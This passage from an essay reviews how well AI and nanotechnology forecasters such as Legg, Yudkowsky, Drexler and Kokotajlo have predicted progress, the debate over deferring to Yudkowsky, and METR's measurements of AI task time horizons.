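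Hall, who had expected an assembler by 2010, predicted in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade. AI had not replaced scientists by 2021.

### Legg and Shulman

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) reviewed a prediction he had held for ten years, that roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2025. He now worked out a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

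He argued that supercomputers were improving so fast that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle for much longer, which left the algorithms. He did not expect neuroscientists to explain the cortex, the brain's outer layer, soon enough to help. He guessed that machine learning, including an early form of deep learning, would provide a substitute within about ten years. His guess about the route to AI was better than Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's.

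Carl Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, objected in the comments that 90% was far too confident. He said Legg would need a good explanation for why other clever people with similar knowledge, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI mostly agreed with him, though he admitted this was probably a biased sample. He later became less certain. In 2009 he gave at most a 10% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036, but in a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

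At the end of 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic learned vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and move a robot arm, came out in 2022. It couldn't process sound but was otherwise close to his description, and it took about 1.3 times as long as he had allowed.

Legg still says 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would come between 2031 and 2034. Legg has kept the same date for well over a decade if "roughly human-level" meant minimal AGI in 2009, but his date has slipped by three to six years if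 it meant full AGI.

Shulman's own forecast was, if anything, too late. In a forum comment from about 2012, he gave a median date near the end of the century for AI that could do almost anything a person can do, assuming no catastrophe intervened. His recent estimates averaged 2083. He expected hardware progress to slow and saw no sign that software for speech, vision or games was improving faster than before, although a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin at about the same time.

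A surprised colleague listed what would have to be true for Shulman to be right, including that the Foresight Institute's people had been far too optimistic about nanotechnology. Shulman replied that so far they had been. He was right about that, but his predicted date for AI now looks late compared with almost everyone else's.

| Forecaster | Made in | What he predicted | Date | Status in October 2026 |
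|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, outside the circle | 1965 | Machine far surpassing anyone at every intellectual activity | By 2000, more likely than not | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any route | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1993 | General-purpose robots in wide use | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1993 | Robots with human-class reasoning | 2030–2040 | Open |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Intellect much smarter than the best humans in nearly every field | By about 2033, later given under 50% | Open |
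| Kurzweil | From 1999 | Computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, roughly on course |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | AI that surpasses humans | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Mean 2028; 90% for 2018–2036 | Open, roughly on course |
| Hall | 2011 | AI replacing scientists and other thinking professions | By 2021 | Missed |
| Shulman | About 2012 | AI able to do almost anything a person can | About 2083 | Open, probably too late |

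### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who went on to run the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the help of three judges. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in how the experts compare with his own circle, but his first finding is favorable to the experts. By his count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

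Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived late. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey began. A poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the experts predicted that this would happen in 2027.

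Perhaps respondents assumed that no milestone on the list had already been met. ChatGPT provides a fairer test, because OpenAI released it three months after the survey ended and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years. The lateness ratios are between about 0.03 and 0.06, a far larger proportional error than anyone made about assemblers, and in the opposite direction.

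Alexander suspects that the experts never had much of a model. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later. It would have become six years later if they always said "about six years away", and it would not have changed if they had settled on a year and learned nothing new. Respondents in 2016 may have picked a comfortable number of years that happened to be correct, and respondents to the later survey picked a similar number when the achievement was months away.

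Their answers on human-level AI were even less stable. In 2016, the experts gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace regarded the two questions as ways of asking the same thing.

The median date has since moved earlier. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a secondary summary, gives 2047 from the 2023 survey. In seven years, the expected wait under the first wording fell from 45 years to 24. The same summary reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect a "weakly general" AI in February 2028 and a general one in July 2033, which is very close to Legg's current dates. A panel of 43 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, expected much slower progress, with a 12% chance of AGI by 2043.

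Professional forecasters find AI difficult. Alexander reports that the Metaculus community beat a simple statistical rule by an average of 1.25 points on 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions. On the 56 questions about AI, the margin was 0.88 points, about 70% as large. It may have been smaller simply because the AI questions were harder.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and superforecasters, has also found that forecasts tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Its median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and a system has since scored 33%. The two figures may refer to different sets of problems, which could explain some of the gap. But several other benchmark results also beat the panel's median forecasts, and a change in this one test can't explain those.

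### The heirs' forecasts

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI's next five years. He described chatbots becoming popular, a boom in investment, and AI assistants in everyday use by 2026. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, although the Diplomacy program only ranked in roughly the top tenth of the players it faced. He expected AI propaganda to distort public life more than it visibly has.

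The story has held up well, and where Kokotajlo was wrong about technical progress, he mostly expected it to be slower than it was. But the story's success is hard to assess because it gave no probabilities for most of its events, so a grader has to decide which details matter. People also remember it because it did well, and nobody has counted the similar stories on the same forum that did badly.

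*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with Alexander and others in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. They compared events with the scenario and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to closer to 75%. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers, at far greater speed and lower cost, in March 2027, 23 months after publication. This would take 35 months at 65% of the predicted pace, until March 2028, or 31 months at 75%, until November 2027.

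These calculations probably understate the delay. In the scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so an early shortfall should also slow later progress. The authors are also assessing their own work, although they did report a shortfall. 2027 was close to the year they thought most likely, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they partly expected progress to lag behind the scenario.

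Still, a pace of 65% to 75% corresponds to a lateness ratio of about 1.3 to 1.5, which is better than all but the assembler forecasts with the most distant dates. The authors could calculate this ratio within a year because the scenario named measurable steps. Nobody could have calculated one in 1996 for Drexler's forecast of 2015.

### Mostly earlier

The circle's AI dates were earlier than most other people's, but clearly worse only in some cases. Yudkowsky's and Hall's forecasts failed outright, as did the first part of Moravec's timetable. Vinge, Bostrom and Legg relied more on measured hardware trends and gave wider ranges or lower probabilities, and their dates could still prove right. It is harder to say whether they did better than AI researchers of the 1990s, because nobody asked those researchers Grace's questions. From 2016 onwards, the comparison slightly favours the circle's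 heirs. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next few years was more accurate than the forecasts of experts surveyed in 2022. *AI 2027* has so far been off by less than those experts were, though in the opposite direction.

For the distant forecasts, the ranking depends on when human-level AI arrives. Legg's average was 2028, and the surveyed researchers' median in 2016 was 2061. If it arrives before the middle of 2044, Legg will have been closer, despite having seven years' less information. Even Yudkowsky's failed guess of 2010 will have been closer than the researchers' median if it arrives before the middle of 2035. His would still have been a bad forecast to act on, since anyone who believed it would have spent the 2000s preparing for something at least sixteen years away.

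## Should a missed nanotechnology forecast reduce trust in the same people on AI?

Someone who trusts an AI forecast less because its author was wrong about assemblers is relying on four premises:

1. The forecaster gave confident dates for assemblers.
2. The dates failed by more than bad luck can explain.
3. The failure came from a habit of judgment that also shapes the forecaster's views on AI.
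4. People believe present AI forecasts largely on this forecaster's authority.

The argument's premises fit some people better than others. Drexler hedged most of his dates, so the argument is weak against him. Yudkowsky gave a 95% range for nanotechnology that ended in 2020 and gave dates for AI in the same years. He later became one of the most influential writers on AI risk, so most of the debate is about him.

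### Garfinkel's case

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated it as almost certain that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Two months later Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, posted *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought Yudkowsky's essay had frightened many readers mainly because of who wrote it, since it offered few new arguments. If the fear was excessive, it could lead people to neglect other risks, damage their mental health and make their community look like a cult.

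Garfinkel argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Deferring here means moving towards a view because of who holds it. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, and called even that extremely high.

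Two of Garfinkel's six examples are forecasts that clearly failed: nanotechnology by 2010, and a superhuman AI from the Singularity Institute around the same time. In 2001 the institute was promoting Flare, a programming language for its AI project, which it promised would solve problems no other language realistically could. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who followed Yudkowsky's work from about 2003, recalled that hardly any effort ever went into Flare. By 2005 Yudkowsky seems to have thought that his latest theory would let a very small team build a general AI. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that builds on these designs.

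Three more examples concern the strength of Yudkowsky's arguments. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI that can reprogram itself and then rapidly overtakes everyone else. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were far too weak for such an extreme forecast. One reason was that a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel replied that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power to train.

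He also thought that Yudkowsky had treated the case for AI risk as nearly decisive in the early 2010s, when it still had large gaps, and had later relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to draw conclusions about how powerful AI would behave. Finally, he thought Yudkowsky seemed never to have publicly taken this record into account.

After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that his post had not supported its overall claim. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the early arguments, which are reasons to give his views extra weight. The post never showed that his mistakes cancelled out those reasons. Garfinkel said he should have either argued that they did or simply presented the post as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he would have qualified or dropped the coherence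 example. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

### Was it more than bad luck?

If everyone who knew the subject expected assemblers by 2010, Yudkowsky's miss would be better evidence about the subject than about him. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), made part of this argument in the comments. He accepted that Yudkowsky had been overconfident about nanotechnology, but "roughly to the same degree as Drexler", the leading authority. He added that following an authority who turns out to be wrong doesn't generally excuse being wrong.

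Drexler's and Yudkowsky's dates were close, but Drexler gave no probability for his, while Yudkowsky was nearly certain of his range. Yudkowsky also had later dates available, in the graph he had set aside and in Brenner's answer to Wired. He can be excused for expecting assemblers too early, since others did too, but not for being so sure.

A commenter objected that our survival perhaps should not count against the forecast, because if nanotechnology had killed everyone by 2010, nobody would be around to mark it correct. Another commenter replied with a thought experiment. You are tied up in a room with your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later you are both alive, and Eli starts to suspect the light fixture instead. If he had been right about the device, your chance of surviving those 720 minutes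 would have been one in a number with 217 digits. The objector conceded the point.

Yudkowsky's forecast was less extreme than Eli's. In 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. Judged on survival alone, his forecast did at least 3.3 times worse than a forecast of 99%. But survivors can also see that nobody has built an assembler, which tests the predicted date more directly.

The objector still felt it was unfair that Eli could never have won money by betting on the bomb. A person who warns of extinction can lose credibility by being wrong but can't gain any by being right. This is a reason to be grateful to people who publish such warnings, but not to believe them more.

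Yudkowsky's AI dates can also be compared with other people's forecasts. One commenter defended his 1999 estimate that a self-improving AI would arrive in 2020. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky gave about a 15% chance to the years from 2025 to 2030, when most people would have said zero and the more thoughtful ones perhaps 1%. If such an AI does arrive in those years, he will have been much closer than they were. But this defence is as selective as anything in Garfinkel's post, because it relies on Yudkowsky's best date and ignores the earlier date, about 2008 or 2010, that his institute published in 2000.

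### Is there a lasting habit?

Many readers objected that Garfinkel should not have used his examples, because he himself called them cherry-picked. One commenter on the LessWrong link-post to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* asked why he would publish something he knew to be misleading. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was confident he could write a more damaging post of the same kind about any other central figure in effective altruism.

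A list of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how many predictions the person made. Someone who makes forty forecasts with 97.5% confidence should expect one to fail. But few people make forty forecasts about technologies that will transform or destroy the world, and fewer still build their careers around them. Garfinkel originally wanted to show that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He chose the examples that came to mind, but labelled them cherry-picked because he doubted he could prove they were representative. Choosing examples this way therefore seriously undermines any estimate of how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but it does less to weaken the claim that he was badly wrong about the beliefs that mattered most to him.

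Habryka's better objection was that both clear misses come from the same early period. They aren't independent evidence of a habit, because Yudkowsky held both beliefs at once and each supported the other. He wanted to build an AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology soon.

Yudkowsky was also young when he wrote the nanotechnology essay, most of it at about 17, with the last revisions at about 20. Habryka compared it to a bad school essay and listed some of his own teenage beliefs, including that each nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel thought the comparison failed because Yudkowsky had thought hard about an unusual belief, founded an organisation on it and given years of his life to it. Bensinger counted this in Yudkowsky's favour because he thought it worse to hold an alarming belief and do nothing.

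Bensinger is right about character, but acting on a belief doesn't make it more accurate. Yudkowsky's youth partly explains the nanotechnology forecast, but it explains less of the 2005 plan for a very small team to build a general AI, because he was in his mid-twenties by then.

Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work, and on his website he tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Commenters disagreed about whether this helps him. One pointed out that if he can disavow his mistakes, so can everyone else. Habryka replied that people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it. Both are right, so whether the disavowal helps him depends on what he learned.

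Bensinger cited a 20,000-word series in which Yudkowsky examined his early errors, with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". Garfinkel's impression was that Yudkowsky mostly explains there why he took so long to fear misaligned AI, not why he was wrong about nanotechnology. In a later mock dialogue, Yudkowsky discusses "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. He excuses the lack of probabilities by saying that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts. But he had published a probability distribution for nanotechnology that year in *The Plan to Singularity*, and it was far too narrow.

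Yudkowsky seems to have changed how he handles dates. Bensinger recalled that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky probably expected AI later than most people who worried about it, and that he expected computers to master the board game Go later than Shulman expected. More recently he has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". Avoiding them may be a sensible response to his early failures, but it also means there will be fewer dates to check.

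Yudkowsky's later arguments are poor evidence of a habit of bad forecasting, because people who know the subject disagree about who won his 2008 debate with Hanson. Garfinkel thought deep learning had favoured Hanson, who stressed computing power and data. Gwern was amazed that anyone could think so. He argued that simple general programs that absorb one field after another as they grow are close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, whereas Hanson had expected many specialised systems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought events looked more like Hanson's account because they were gradual and spread across many groups, but that Hanson's timelines looked bad.

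There was much more agreement that Yudkowsky is too sure of his views. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disliked the post and wanted most readers to give Yudkowsky's views more weight, also considered him systematically overconfident. Another admirer, who ranked him among the ten best people in the world to defer to on AI, said the same. As an example, commenters said he treats the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as obviously true. Christiano broadly agreed with him about the physics but objected to his comparing its certainty to that of the Earth going round the Sun. Since even his defenders make this criticism, overconfidence, rather than a tendency to give early dates, is the habit most likely to have lasted from 1999.

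### How much depends on Yudkowsky?

Yudkowsky's mistakes matter less to a forecast that doesn't depend on him. Many current AI forecasts come from AI laboratories, academic surveys and forecasting panels, and most of the people behind them never predicted an assembler. Legg and the researchers in Grace's surveys gave their own dates, which would have just as much support if Yudkowsky had never written about nanotechnology. Garfinkel made a similar point about danger, noting that many experts other than Yudkowsky are very concerned about AI.

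People can agree without having reached their views independently. One commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and gave a similar estimate of the danger. Another replied that Soares could hardly have become head of MIRI if he disagreed. His agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a stranger's would be, though he may still be right.

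Gwern's main defence of Yudkowsky raises the same problem on a larger scale. Garfinkel had cited a survey in which researchers at AI safety organisations gave less weight to Yudkowsky's original disaster scenario than they had when they entered the field. Gwern answered that Yudkowsky was almost alone in his concern in the 1990s, and that the surveyed organisations would not exist without him. He argued that it made no sense to count a small retreat from Yudkowsky's views against him while ignoring how far the field had moved towards them.

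Garfinkel replied with the example of a hypothetical forecaster who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, though not to near 50%. The forecaster would deserve credit for drawing attention to the danger, but his estimate could still have been much too high. If Gwern is right that the field grew out of Yudkowsky's work, its members' agreement with him is weaker evidence that he is right, because many of them learned about the question from him.

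Yudkowsky may not have been quite so central. Another commenter cited a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky favored letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom had to explain that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to behave morally. This became one of the basic ideas in the case for AI risk, and Yudkowsky learned at least part of it from Bostrom.

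The premise that people accept AI forecasts on the authority of those who made the failed nanotechnology forecasts is weak for forecasts of when AI will arrive, because these now come from many sources. It is stronger for very high estimates of the chance of extinction, especially among people who learned about the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. Even among them, it applies only to those who take his word without checking his reasons.

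### When the argument matters more than its author

In a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky explained why a good argument makes its author's reputation less relevant. An expert's opinion is useful because experts usually have good reasons for their opinions. Once a listener has the reasons and can judge them, the expert's identity adds little. Similarly, a proof is still valid if every step holds, even if its author has a bad reputation. If A is the argument and E is its author's expertise, then P(claim | A and E) is close to P(claim | A).

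Several commenters on Garfinkel's post objected that Yudkowsky had explained at length why he expected disaster, so a critic could answer his reasons without discussing his youth. One commenter called attacks on a person's credibility a "severe epistemic transgression". Garfinkel agreed that examining arguments is usually more useful, and he had done so elsewhere. But he thought that a newcomer with ten hours to study the risks of nanotechnology, and no training in chemistry or engineering, might do better to spend most of that time finding out who believes what and how much to trust each person.

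The better a reader is at spotting mistakes, the less the author's record matters. Suppose 80% of a reliable author's arguments are sound, compared with 30% of an unreliable author's. A reader who accepts every sound argument and catches 90% of flawed ones can be about 98% sure of an argument that passes inspection if its author is reliable, and 81% sure if the author is unreliable. If the reader catches only half of the flawed arguments, those figures fall to 89% and 46%.

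Anyone could check the multiplication in one comment from the LessWrong discussion, whatever the commenter's record. Commenters were arguing about how much a superintelligent program could do on a 286, a computer chip from the 1980s, and this one calculated whether the chip could process three small images fast enough to catch a ball thrown from 10 to 15 feet away. Each image had 76,800 pixels, and the simplest useful processing would take 14.4 microseconds per pixel, or 1.1 seconds per image. Three images would take 3.3 seconds, and the ball would have landed by then.

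Then an engineer who had written computer vision software explained that nobody would process every pixel. A program could begin with one pixel in sixteen, find the thrower, and look only at that part of later images. Even without that last step, checking a sixteenth of the pixels at the same speed would reduce the time from 3.3 seconds to about 0.2. The arithmetic had been right, but the conclusion depended on an assumption that most readers would not know to question. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay that a better authority is more likely to know about evidence that the argument leaves out.

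Authority also matters when an argument ends in a judgment that nobody else can reproduce. Readers could check the facts behind Yudkowsky's 1999 nanotechnology forecast, but not how he got from those facts to a date of 2010, so anyone who accepted the date was trusting his sense of timing. One commenter suspected that people treat his estimates of AI doom in much the same way, reading the arguments on both sides but letting Yudkowsky weigh them. The commenter attributed this to his confidence, his emotional writing and his references to complicated models that he often leaves unexplained.

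Bensinger objected that "Death with Dignity" followed hundreds of thousands of words of explanation. Another commenter doubted that many of the people who now agreed with Yudkowsky had read that explanation, because the conversations were very long, badly organised and had no summaries. People who only remember that he sounded sure need his nanotechnology record to judge his AI forecasts much more than people who worked through the conversations do.

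### Drexler's standing on AI

Drexler now writes about AI too, and *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* warmly recommends his work. Its author has followed Drexler's thinking on AI for more than a decade and thinks he has an unusually deep sense of how future technology may work. The critic who listed Drexler's 1995 predictions did so in a comment on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, and asked why anyone should care what he predicts today.

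Drexler's defenders pointed out that in *Engines of Creation* he had predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined one, and the web appeared on time. They added that he had almost entirely stopped saying when technologies would arrive. One defender said he had never considered Drexler especially good at timelines and recommended him only for his ideas about what was possible. He said readers could try Drexler's work and decide whether it improved their thinking.

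The critic, who thought Drexler had been wrong about the shape of the future as well as its timing, still objected that the essay had singled out Drexler when hundreds of other people discuss AI, many with more expertise and without such a record. The critic had found a real gap in the defence, because "read him but don't defer to him" doesn't address how to choose whom to read. A reader with little time has to make that choice before seeing any arguments.

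*How and why to read Drexler on AI* warns that his writing is abstract, dense and hard work. A reader may need many hours to find out whether it is worth reading, and until then has to rely on a recommendation. Drexler's record is a fair reason to hesitate, but it should count for less once the reader understands a particular argument well enough to look for mistakes in it.

Drexler's case also shows how little a missed assembler date reveals about a person's views on AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) observed that people first imagined advanced AI by extrapolating from human thought, because the AI of the time was so rudimentary. He argued that researchers could now learn from the many systems that exist, and should rethink how superintelligent AI is likely to emerge. He expects many AI systems rather than a single agent, while Yudkowsky imagined one AI rapidly overtaking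 the world. Both expected assemblers by 2015 or earlier, so a reader can't use the missed dates alone to decide which of them to distrust about AI. Garfinkel cites Drexler's objections to coherence arguments in his case against Yudkowsky.

### Dates, confidence and danger

A forecast usually combines a date, a level of confidence, and a claim about what is possible or dangerous. The nanotechnology record has different implications for each.

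A missed nanotechnology forecast bears most directly on the same person's dates for AI. Readers have good reason to distrust a year that Hall or Kurzweil chose, unless a measured trend in something close to the predicted ability supports it. Drexler and Yudkowsky now give readers fewer dates to distrust, since both mostly avoid naming years.

Readers can correct for overconfidence more easily than for a bad argument, because they can keep the view and lower its probability. Ngo recommended doing this with Yudkowsky's views. In his example, an organisation's value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's central claims, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and Ngo thinks are 10% likely. A donor could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and give Ngo's figure the rest. The result is about 20% (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1), twice Ngo's figure. Ngo thought that a factor of two would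 seldom change a funding decision, and that identifying important ideas early mattered more than exact probabilities. He also considered a mixed track record unavoidable for someone breaking new ground.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to act now. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction helps in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it helps in half of them, making the work worth 5,000 times as much. Shah had the 99.99% figure second-hand, and others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. Even at 95%, the work is worth 500 times as much as at 99.99%. Most of the practical harm from overconfidence comes from such extreme estimates, and people who have once been wrong at 95% have given others a reason not to take their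 extreme estimates on trust.

The missed dates are much weaker evidence about whether a technology is possible or dangerous. Yudkowsky's 1999 warning assumed that nanotechnology would arrive soon and that people would misuse it. It did not arrive, so the second assumption remains untested. Bensinger still finds the warning reasonable, because a machine that can build almost anything can build weapons, and some people would use them. Readers have to judge that argument on its merits, as they do the claim that a powerful AI would be dangerous.

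Nanotechnology has also been part of Yudkowsky's account of AI. When Hanson asked in 2008 about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except near the end, "after the AI gets nanotechnology". In a later discussion of nanotechnology, one commenter doubted that AI would speed up its development more than tenfold, arguing that greater intelligence doesn't shorten many of the steps in engineering new arrangements of matter. If assemblers are as hard to build as the past forty years suggest, the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would need more time or a different route to power, whatever one thinks of his judgment.

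## Does the progress of deep learning break the comparison?

People can test AI systems, measure how fast they improve and pay to use them, and some of the world's largest companies are competing to build better ones. In the 1990s nobody could do any of this with an assembler, and no large programme was trying to build one. Molecular manufacturing is therefore a poor comparison for forecasts about AI systems much like today's. But many forecasts are about far more capable systems, and some include a superintelligence that builds assemblers.

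### Working systems and a measured trend

The best-known measurement of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it act over many steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

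METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gets the estimate by fitting a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

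OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in the table METR (2026) published in January. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview three years after GPT-4's release and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. That is at least 274 times as long, or about eight doublings, one every four and a half months. Building with a microscope tip, by contrast, was no faster in 2026 than in 1989.

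The 16-hour figure is less certain than the others. METR warns that values above it are unreliable, because its tests contained too few tasks that the best models failed. The problem had begun by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

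METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still growing quickly but becoming harder to measure.

The rate of improvement is more reliable than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the recent pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about five months.

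However, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the progress since GPT-4 was easier than it looks. But leaving out the progress below 30 minutes doesn't slow the trend. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. The horizon reached 16 hours about 15 months later, which required a doubling every three to four months.

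The Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, shows similar progress. Epoch scored GPT-4 at 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success, so the 41-point increase also corresponds to about eight doublings. This conversion comes from comparing the two measures, so they aren't independent, but the index covers much more than software.

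Forecasters who predict a measured trend can find out quickly that they were wrong. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. By contrast, it took twenty years to find out that the date Drexler gave in 1995 for the assembler was wrong.

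### Something to sell

*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the companies' investment plans after their first-quarter results. The total for one year is about 16 times the highest estimate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's spending since 2001. It overstates the companies' spending on AI because it includes ordinary cloud computing and things like Amazon's warehouses, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than anyone ever spent on assemblers.

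The AI laboratories also have customers. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion at the end of July. Axios (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion in September. Both figures are unaudited and scale up recent revenue to a full year, which makes a company look stronger than it is if its growth stops. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so investors should get better figures.

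The product that AI laboratories sell is also a tool for making the next one, whereas protein drugs brought assemblers little closer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. When customers find that an agent writes bad code, fixing the fault also helps OpenAI's own researchers.

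But spending is running ahead of sales. The two laboratories' annualized revenues total about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the four companies' investment plans. This comparison is loose, because the four companies have other profitable businesses and earn money from AI themselves. Still, some of the investment makes sense only if later models earn much more than today's. If they don't, investors may spend less, and the measured trend could slow. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2035 is also predicting that the investment will continue.

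### Brains and cells

Both technologies have a working example in nature, the cell for assemblers and the brain for AI, but neither example can be used to predict when engineers will match it.

The brain is a closer precedent for human-level AI than the cell was for Drexler's assembler. Human-level AI would do what brains already do, whereas Drexler wanted machines to work with hard, dry materials, such as diamond, that ribosomes can't make. But superintelligence, like the assembler, lacks a close natural precedent, since no known brain greatly surpasses the best human brains at everything.

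### From tasks to jobs

The graph that Yudkowsky set aside in 1999 tracked size, which turned out to be the wrong measure for predicting assemblers. A sceptic can make the same complaint about AI time horizons. They measure how well AI does on METR's tasks, but a forecast of transformative AI also depends on how well AI does whole jobs.

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. Most of the tasks involve computing. They also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and require judgments about quality. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

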